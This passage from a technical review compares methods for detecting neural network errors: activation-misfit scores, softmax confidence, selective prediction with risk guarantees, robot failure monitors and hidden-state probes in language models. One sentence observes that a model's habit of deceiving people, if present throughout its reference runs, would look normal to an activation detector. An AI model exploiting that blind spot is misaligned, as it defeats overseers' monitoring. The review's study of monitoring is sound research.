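With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the variance of the sum is 1,090, compared with 100 if the scores were independent. The true standard deviation is therefore 3.3 times the value the detector uses. If the sum is normally distributed, a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary cases flags about 24%.

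The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how activations vary together, but estimating this requires a lot of data. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries. The standard estimate of this matrix has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the distance is undefined. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by using one matrix for all classes, but this assumes that activations vary together in the same way for dogs as for trucks.

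A covariance matrix also records only how pairs of activations vary together, and some combinations have effects unlike those of their parts. In another of Hewitt's experiments, two vectors each steered a model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

### What the output leaves out

Under the Rasch model, a person's total score contains all the information about ability in their answers. This isn't true if the questions measure different abilities. Sijtsma and Meijer give this as one explanation for why someone might do better on hard questions than on easy ones.

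A network's output is a much poorer summary of its activations than a test score is of the answers. The label "dog" covers poodles, greyhounds and cartoon dogs, and a language model can answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Suppose a reference set of 1,000 correct "yes" answers contains 990 about geography and 10 about chemistry. A new "yes" about chemistry would have unusual activations for a "yes" even if it was correct, so the detector would mostly be responding to the topic.

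One way to fix this is to compare each answer only with answers on the same topic, using $p(a \mid y, t)$, where $t$ is the topic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar when they fitted each safety benchmark separately. However, this leaves fewer reference examples for each comparison. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly over 50 topics and two possible answers, each combination has only 10.

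The network's output has an advantage over estimated ability because it is known exactly, without an estimation error like the one that reduces the variance of $l_z$. But misfit can still disappear in a similar way. Wrong answers on a test lower the ability estimate, which makes those answers less surprising. Activations typical of cats push a network's output towards "cat", and if the output becomes "cat", the mismatch is gone.

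### Whether the reference set is ordinary and stable

A network's reference set may contain mistakes, just as a human reference group may contain people who cheated. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping only examples with correct outputs, as Cheng and colleagues did, but the network may still have reached those outputs in an unsound way. For example, if it recognises dogs by the grass behind them, the normal pattern for "dog" will include activations caused by grass.

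Another advantage of using activations is that the detector can compare a network with its own earlier runs, whereas an auditor checking benchmark answers has to compare it with models from other companies. But any habit present throughout those earlier runs, including deceiving people, will look normal.

Stability is harder to achieve. A test question can keep roughly the same difficulty for years, but further training can change a network's activations. The change may be only partial, since Shone and Dunlap report in the second part of their study that further training reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier. Developers would still need to check the reference set after each update and probably collect a new one.

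Mixture-of-experts models also sort their inputs internally, using a router that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. inneratom-ai found that these neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, an ordinary clustering method that grouped the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. If the router later sends a different mix of tokens to a group, the group's old reference set may no longer describe normal behaviour.

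### Cutoffs without a known distribution

Theory predicts how $l_z$ varies on a long test among people who fit the model, at least after correction. No comparable theory covers activations in general. If activations are Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance has a known exact distribution, but activations in language models can have heavier tails. Under a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, a value at least four standard deviations from the mean is about 22 times as common as under a Gaussian.

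The fix is to set the cutoff from data, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did for $l_z$. The data should be ordinary examples that developers did not use to build the detector. This method needs no formula, and a network can often process far more examples than an exam has test-takers.

A cutoff set from data is still imprecise when the target false alarm rate is low. With 1,000 ordinary examples, a 1% cutoff depends on the 10 most unusual ones, and the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Setting a separate cutoff for each label or topic requires this many examples for each one. The rate applies only to inputs like those used to set the cutoff, so a detector whose cutoff was set on geography questions may raise many more false alarms on chemistry questions.

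### One respondent or one answer

Person fit and activation checks also differ in purpose. A tester uses 40 answers from one person to decide whether that person's score is a fair summary, whereas someone running an activation check uses thousands of activations from one run to decide whether to trust one answer. The test-taker in the table at the start of this section therefore corresponds to a single run of the network, not to the network itself. One strange run does not show that a model is outside its competence.

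A closer analogue of person fit would combine misfit over many answers on one topic. This is a proposal, not an established method, and the detectors of 2018 and 2019 scored images one at a time. For each answer, a developer would calculate a misfit score $z_i$, scaled so that ordinary answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with higher values meaning greater misfit. The combined score for $n$ answers would be

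$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

Suppose misfit on organic chemistry questions averages 0.3 standard deviations above normal. If the scores are normally distributed, a single answer passes a 5% cutoff only 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary answer. The combined score for 100 independent answers averages 3 standard deviations above normal and passes the cutoff 91% of the time. The questions would have to differ from one another, since 100 rewordings of one question would give little more information than a single answer.

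Developers could also examine how misfit changes with difficulty. In their work on the person response function, Sijtsma and Meijer group questions by difficulty and test whether a person's success rate ever rises significantly from one group to the next harder one. Grouping a language model's questions the same way could show whether misfit starts to rise at a certain difficulty, and whether accuracy falls there too.

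High combined misfit could still have a harmless cause. If organic chemistry is rare in the reference set, even a model that has mastered it would score high. To rule this out, the developer would need to include equally rare topics that the model is known to handle well.

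## Failure prediction and selective prediction

Researchers built most of the image detectors of 2018 and 2019 to spot unfamiliar inputs, but a person deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know whether it is wrong. Failure prediction means scoring answers to separate wrong ones from right ones without access to the true answers. In selective prediction, the system answers when that score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by handing the photograph to a person.

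Either task can use any score, so misfit has to be compared with much simpler ones. The main alternative is softmax confidence, which a classifier calculates anyway.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters in the 1950s, worked out when such a system should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$, abstaining costs $c_a$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the most probable answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

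$$p < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as asking for a second opinion, the system should give its own diagnosis only when $p$ is at least 0.95.

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is correct, and softmax confidence is often higher than that. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 98.1% confidence on 1,000 images but labelled only 92.4% of them correctly. A system that applied the rule to those confidences would answer too often. Developers can avoid the problem by using confidence only to rank the answers and choosing the threshold from data.

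### Coverage, risk and the curve that joins them

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Let $s_i$ be a score that is higher for less trustworthy answers, and let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the system answers whenever $s_i \le \tau$, then for $N$ questions

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} e_i\, \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\}}$$

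Suppose a network answers ten questions and gets three wrong. One score ranks the wrong answers last, and another ranks them third, sixth and tenth. The table shows the selective risk as the system accepts more answers from the top of each ranking.

| Coverage | Wrong answers ranked last | Wrong answers ranked 3rd, 6th and 10th |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 29% |
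| 80% | 13% | 25% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

At 70% coverage, the better ranking gives zero risk, while the other leaves two wrong answers among the top seven, a risk of 29%. At full coverage, both rankings give the same risk.

A plot of risk against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

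where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ top-ranked answers. The better ranking has an AURC of 0.065 and the other 0.217, while a random ranking would average 0.3. Lower is better, but no ranking of these ten answers can reach zero, because at full coverage the three mistakes always count. Subtracting the best possible value, 0.065, gives the excess AURC, which is 0 for the better ranking and 0.153 for the other.

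Plain AURC measures both the network's accuracy and the quality of the ranking, so it suits methods that change the network. Excess AURC measures only the quality of the ranking.

### Softmax confidence as the baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* showed that softmax confidence ranks answers well even when its value is misleading. The table gives some of its error-detection results.

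| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |

If a digit classifier's confidence is nearly always above 99% when it is right and 86% when it is wrong, then 86% is a warning, even though it seems far too high for a wrong answer. The values are so high partly because softmax uses the exponential function, which turns modest differences between raw scores into large differences in probability.

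Softmax confidence also separated some unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.95 for scenes shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs closely resembled the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on words from blogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

### The 2022 comparison

By 2022, several research communities were developing scores to detect a classifier's failures, and each had its own tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) was the first to compare the main methods on the same tests.

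They used six collections of images: microscope slides of tissue, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, a set of everyday objects and animals grouped into 13 broad classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Besides ordinary test images, they used three kinds of changed input. They illustrate these with a network that tells apes from bears:

- In a corruption shift, the picture is noisy or blurred but still shows an ape. The study used 15 types of corruption at five strengths.
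- In a sub-class shift, the picture shows a breed of ape that was missing from the training data. "Ape" is still the right label.
- In a new-class shift, the picture shows a meerkat or a house number, so neither label is right.

Some of the methods score the output of a single run, using softmax confidence, the entropy of the probabilities or the largest raw score. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and combines the outputs. ConfidNet trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class. Two other methods train the classifier to output its own confidence or abstention score. The last method is the Mahalanobis distance, which Jaeger and colleagues applied to a vision transformer, a larger network already trained on a large, general collection of photographs.

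No published method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. Softmax confidence, from one run or averaged over the dropout runs, was the best or close to the best on ordinary images, corruptions and sub-class shifts. Some methods did best on individual datasets but poorly on others. For example, ConfidNet halved the AURC from 0.010 to 0.005 on ordinary tissue slides but raised it from 0.062 to 0.143 on ordinary wildlife photographs.

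The results for the vision transformer show where an activation distance helped. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary images | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
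| House numbers, digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |
| House numbers, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Wildlife, species left out of training | 267 | 360 |

The distance did better only on some new classes. The new-class tests also left out images from familiar classes that the network had mislabelled, so missing those errors did not lower a method's score.

ConfidNet's results also show why Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of softmax confidence. But training with dropout had made the network more accurate, and the dropout version had the lower AURC on both datasets.

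The study also found that rounding had put softmax confidence at a disadvantage in many comparisons, so a new method could appear to beat it for that reason alone. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32-bit precision, which rounds very high values to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits.

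The study is discouraging for the misfit hypothesis but not decisive, because the Mahalanobis distance was the only method it tested that looked for unusual activations. It didn't test stored on-off patterns or Gram matrices. But later work has mostly agreed with its findings. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones based on the output.

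### Why detectors of strange inputs miss ordinary mistakes

Suppose a classifier mislabels 60 of 900 ordinary photographs and 20 of 100 cartoons. A detector that flags every cartoon and nothing else identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but it catches only 20 of the classifier's 80 errors, and 80 of its 100 flags fall on correct labels.

Many mistakes happen on familiar inputs that lie between two classes. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and 133 of them were cats labelled "dog" or dogs labelled "cat".

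The energy score, which Shah used on apple leaves, shows how the two aims conflict. It is based on $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which depends on the overall size of the raw scores $z_j$, whereas softmax confidence depends only on the differences between them. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a dog gets raw scores of 12 for dog and 11.5 for cat. The energy quantity is high, at 12.5, so the image seems familiar, but the softmax confidence is only 62%. A teapot might get 3 for dog and −2 for cat. The energy quantity is low, at 3.0, so the image seems unfamiliar, but the softmax confidence is 99%.

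*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports this pattern on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Energy was better than softmax confidence at separating pictures of textures from ordinary images, with an AUROC of 0.905 against 0.872. Softmax confidence was better at separating wrong predictions from correct ones on ordinary images, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.758 for energy.

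The same work also improves on the softmax confidence baseline by treating unusual training images differently, so that the network doesn't learn to be very confident about pictures that fit their labels poorly. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this lowered the AURC from 0.073 to 0.065. The gain came from retraining the network, not from inspecting its activations for misfit.

### Adding misfit to confidence

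Gogulapati's main experiment is close to a direct test of the misfit hypothesis. It measured how far an image's activations in the last layer before the output were from the average for the predicted class. Misclassified images were further away on average (0.71) than correctly classified ones (0.56). But softmax confidence predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.923 compared with 0.822 for distance. The 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy by distance included 48 errors, compared with 8 among the 5,000 ranked most trustworthy by softmax confidence.

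Combining the distance with confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. This doesn't prove that the distance added no information, because a combination that gave it very little weight would have done about as well as confidence alone. Gogulapati fitted the combination to 1,000 images that included only 76 errors, using a method designed to produce accurate probabilities instead of a good ranking. The experiment also used only one training run and a simple distance that ignores how activations vary together.

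A more careful combination did beat softmax confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, suspected that most activation distances duplicate the output. Such distances largely measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, and softmax confidence already reflects that. Their detector therefore removes the 512 directions in which the activations vary most and works with what remains. It measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly labelled training image of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

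$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ using ordinary images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax confidence always counted for more. They tested five networks on ImageNet photographs with added corruptions, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on three of the networks.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Best activation score alone | Combination |
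|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8106 | 0.8406 |

Measured by excess AURC, the combination matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 network and test set pairings. Misfit therefore carries some information that confidence lacks, but the gains in the table are all below 0.01. They tend to be largest where softmax confidence is weakest.

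The experiments also support Shin and Kim's suspicion about duplication. On one network, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC of activation scores by 0.056 when the scores were used alone. Combining the scores with softmax confidence shrank this gain to about 0.002, though it remained useful on the difficult photographs.

### Spectral analysis of a classifier's layers

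*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports a much larger advantage over confidence. The method treats the activations at five points in a network as signals, like sound recordings, and describes each by its frequencies, its patterns at several scales and simple statistics such as the variance. A second, small network learns from these descriptions to predict whether the classifier's label is wrong. Because this second network learns from known errors, the method is closer to a probe than to a misfit detector.

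The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.79, compared with 0.505 for softmax confidence. The three training runs behind that average varied widely, with AUROCs of 0.500 (no better than chance), 0.909 and 0.962.

The figure for softmax confidence is also hard to believe. The classifier was 94% accurate, and Hendrycks and Gimpel, Jaeger and colleagues, and Gogulapati all found AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 classifiers of similar accuracy. Only the best of the three runs would beat a baseline in that range. The second network also trained on errors from the validation set, and the test errors came from the same set, so the training and test errors may overlap.

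There is also little support for Arunan J's motivating idea, that the frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier is wrong. The change was only 1.9% larger on average, and a detector based on that difference alone would have an AUROC of roughly 0.54. Leaving out the frequency descriptions raised the AUROC of one run from 0.909 to 0.958.

### Robot policies

A robot's failure unfolds over time, so a detector has to be early as well as accurate. Recent studies examine activations inside vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of three such models into features. They kept the features that reliably matched a describable fact, such as "the gripper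 is about to close". They then trained a monitor on how these features behave in successful and failed attempts. The monitor raised an alarm when its failure score stayed high for several frames.

| Model and setting | AUROC | Successful attempts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 3% to 5% |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.99 | 3% |
| LingBot-VLA, two simulated tasks | 0.58 and 0.72 | 4% and 2% |
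| π0.5, two tasks on a real robot | 0.70 and 0.60 | 13% and 0% |

The scores were low partly because the monitor was given little evidence of failure. On one LingBot-VLA task, most failures happened after the frames used for scoring. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Another version of the monitor, specified in advance, did better there, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.70.

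Most alarms came after the failure had begun. Ahmed and colleagues say a failure begins when the robot drops the object, or when a set share of successful attempts would have reached a stage that the failed attempt never reaches, whichever is earlier. On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor caught 99% of failures, with a median delay of 10 steps. On OpenVLA, one version of the monitor raised 7% to 21% of its alarms before the failure began. They consider a low share of such early alarms a strength, because a very early alarm may be a reaction to a harmless difference between attempts.

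However, an alarm does little to prevent failure if the robot can no longer recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed attempt. They restored saved states of the simulation and let OpenVLA try again from each. The point of no return is the earliest state they tested after which the estimated chance of recovery never rose above 10%. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.81 over whole attempts, but 0.71 before the point of no return. The next table shows the trade-off at three alarm thresholds.

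| Predicted failure probability needed | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Some of this early skill may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a detector that could only tell these two tasks apart would predict failure better than chance.

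Neither robot study compared its detector with the model's confidence. Ahmed and colleagues compared theirs with a monitor that used the full activations and with a time limit. Rogers and colleagues compared theirs with one that used the full activations and with a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. A comparison with confidence was possible because OpenVLA produces its movements as tokens, each with a probability. The studies therefore show that activations carry information about failure, but they don't show that the output lacks this information.

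### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Even with a good ranking, the developer still has to choose a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes how to choose one so that the error rate among accepted answers very probably stays below a chosen limit $\alpha$. The method works with any score.

The developer first fixes a list of candidate thresholds. Next, the developer collects a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that played no part in building the score. For each threshold, the developer counts the accepted answers, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. The observed error rate $k/n$ could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper bound on the true rate:

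$$U = \text{BetaInv}(1 - \delta;\; k + 1,\; n - k)$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, where BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With no errors, it simplifies to $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, 59 accepted answers without an error are enough for a bound just under 5%. Finally, the developer picks the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$.

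Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so with $K$ candidates the calculation uses $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. With 20 candidates, the developer needs 117 error-free answers instead of 59. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but their printed algorithm omits it and takes its thresholds from the calibration scores, so the proof does not cover that algorithm.

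Gogulapati applied the same approach to the CIFAR-10 classifier, with an error limit of 5% and 1,000 calibration images. The chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, of which the classifier mislabelled 15 (1.8%). The upper bound on the error rate was 4.03% after correcting for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. On the test set, the system accepted 8,482 of 10,000 images and mislabelled 174 of those it accepted (2.05%).

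The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but coverage is lower. With 250 calibration images, the entropy threshold still accepted 71% of test images, while no threshold on the activation distance qualified. A guarantee is therefore not evidence that a score detects errors well. It also applies only to the average over accepted answers, not to any individual answer.

### When the guarantee lapses

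The calculation assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a system accepts 90% of its answers to easy questions, of which 1% are wrong, and 50% of its answers to hard questions, of which 16% are wrong. If 80% of questions are easy, 2.8% of all accepted answers are wrong. If 80% are hard, 11.3% are wrong, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

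Salem, Pontes and colleagues found this effect with language models answering school science questions (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). When they changed the mix of questions, a standard calibrated threshold exceeded their 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Even when the mix stayed the same, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, more than the intended 5%. Chance variation in the test samples probably explains part of that excess.

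The proposed remedy is to calibrate separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as easy, medium and hard. With these thresholds and an unchanged mix of questions, no trial with Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. The developer must also know the groups in advance. The calibration set contains no evidence about an entirely new kind of question, so the 5% or 10% limit is not guaranteed to hold for answers to such questions.

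### When errors are rare

Most flags can be false alarms when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of a detector with an AUROC of 0.79. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of answers is wrong, and the detector flags a fraction $d$ of wrong answers and $f$ of right ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Even a much better detector, which catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of right answers, raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, it flags 1,080 answers, of which only 90 (8.3%) are wrong. That share would be 32% if 5% of all answers were wrong and 69% if 20% were. For half of the flagged answers to be wrong at an error rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.9% without losing any detections.

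In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests of a digit classifier, softmax confidence separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But the classifier mislabeled only 1.7% of the digits, and the share of flagged labels that were actually wrong, averaged over detection rates, was about 48%.

A detector that is usually wrong when it raises a flag may still be useful. Withholding all 1,080 flagged answers in the example above leaves 10 errors among the remaining 8,920 answers, which cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.11%. However, 990 of the withheld answers are right. By Chow's reasoning, withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 12 times as bad as an abstention.

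## What a language model's hidden states add to its visible output

In Shin and Kim's tests on image classifiers, adding misfit to softmax confidence raised the average AUROC for detecting errors by less than 0.01. Language models need a separate test because their output contains much more than one confidence value. A detector can read the question and answer, look up the probability of each token, and ask the model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. Hidden states are worth examining only if they improve error detection beyond what a detector achieves with all of this information.

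Many studies leave out part of that comparison, and sometimes the text alone is enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Four of them include both a right and a wrong answer in the text the language model reads. On one of these four, a simple score based on the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. A detector that reads hidden states could do just as well by picking up the same differences in wording.

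Question difficulty can also mislead, because a detector can do well just by recognising the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with several baselines built from the prompt. One baseline used only each question's category, and the models' accuracy ranged from 20% to 62% across categories. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, which is less than the variation between rounds of testing. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse.

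### The gain over a combined baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran one of the fairest tests so far. They first built the best baseline they could from everything except the hidden states, then measured how much the hidden states improved it. They call the improvement the conditional gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

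Here $S^*$ is the combined baseline and $H$ stands for the hidden states. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.82 and adding hidden states raises it to 0.85, the gain is 0.03, regardless of how well the hidden states perform alone.

The test used two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two cybersecurity tasks. In the open recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier in a public catalogue. A response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. A real identifier that belonged to something else counted as right, so this task measures invention more than accuracy. The other task used multiple-choice questions with four options. Qwen made errors in 8% of its recall responses and 18% of its multiple-choice answers. Llama made errors in 4% of its recall responses and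 19% of its multiple-choice answers.

The baseline combined five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifier or the chosen letter
- surface features, such as the length of the response or of the chosen option
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
- signals from generation, mainly token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
- the prompt, including the question and any options.

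Li, Ma and Wang trained one logistic regression on each of the five kinds of information and another to combine their scores. The version with hidden states added a sixth score, from a logistic regression on the hidden state about 70% of the way through the layers, and was otherwise the same.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
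| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Li, Ma and Wang also set a stricter threshold in advance, requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.02, and only Llama's multiple-choice result met it.

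The gain depends on what the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the baseline in the table contained only the text of the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.769 and the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Their abstract gives 0.039 as the gain on multiple choice, but that figure is for Llama alone with the full-response baseline, not an average. Qwen usually returned just a letter, so adding its full response made little difference.

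Removing token probabilities and agreement between answers had a much larger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, even though the combined detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compared hidden states only with the text would have overstated how much they add.

On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the 0.820 of the full baseline, which combines all five kinds of signals. The combined detector's improvement is 0.023 over the generation signals alone, compared with 0.029 over the full baseline.

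### Little room left to improve

Hidden states detected errors better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added much less to the visible output because of a ceiling effect. Qwen's recall baseline was so close to perfect that a flawless detector would have improved on it by only 0.011.

The baseline was this strong because knowing which identifier the model had produced gave an AUROC of 0.983 by itself. This is probably due to memorisation: if a model keeps inventing the same identifier, a detector whose training data included it can flag it again without any other evidence.

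Better use of the hidden states still added little to the baseline. Li, Ma and Wang turned each of Qwen's identifiers into a separate statement that the identifier exists, ran the model on that statement, and used the hidden states from that run. The AUROC of the hidden states alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

One way to allow for the ceiling is to divide each gain by the gap between the baseline's AUROC and 1. On open recall, hidden states closed about 14% of that gap for both models. On multiple choice, with full responses in the baseline, they closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The two tasks look much more alike on this measure, though the recall figures are imprecise. Qwen's recall interval runs from about 5% to 25%.

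Another analysis divided the identifiers into five groups and tested the detectors on one group at a time. Qwen's recall baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029. The researchers also labelled the responses differently in this analysis, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. They do fit the idea that familiar identifiers made the original baseline so strong.

Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Li, Ma and Wang ran them in compressed form on a single subject. A larger model's hidden states might carry more information about errors, but its token probabilities and repeated answers might too, so the gain from using hidden states could be larger or smaller.

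### Two answers to the same question

Another way to deal with difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Each test question contained a few facts and rules, and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown.

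Kirin trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer would be right. Earlier versions of the study used all the reasoning up to the final-answer line. A later check of 510 questions found that 56% of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been scoring an answer already given. The new test therefore used only the first 48 tokens, and only responses that had not yet given an answer.

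On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But long proofs contain errors more often, and the probe might only have been detecting long proofs. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including prompt length and the number of reasoning steps needed. Kirin also gave the baseline the correct option because the hidden states already contained information about it, though nobody would know the correct option for a new question.

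| Information used | AUROC across questions | Right answer ranked above wrong answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the true gain could be zero. The probe also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which kept difficulty constant, and ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). The hidden states therefore contained more than a measure of difficulty.

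Part of the information in the hidden states seems to reflect how early a response reached its conclusion. The wrong response reached its conclusion sooner than the right one in 78% of all such pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

The text also contained this information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked the right answer higher in 75% of the 73 pairs. The hidden states therefore did better than token probabilities, but no better than this classifier.

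A stronger baseline used four finished answers to each question, combining the agreement between them with their length, their token probabilities and the question facts. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve selective prediction. The probe's main advantage is speed, since it gives a score after 48 tokens.

Kirin could not confirm the within-question result elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on the logic questions with another version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

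### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

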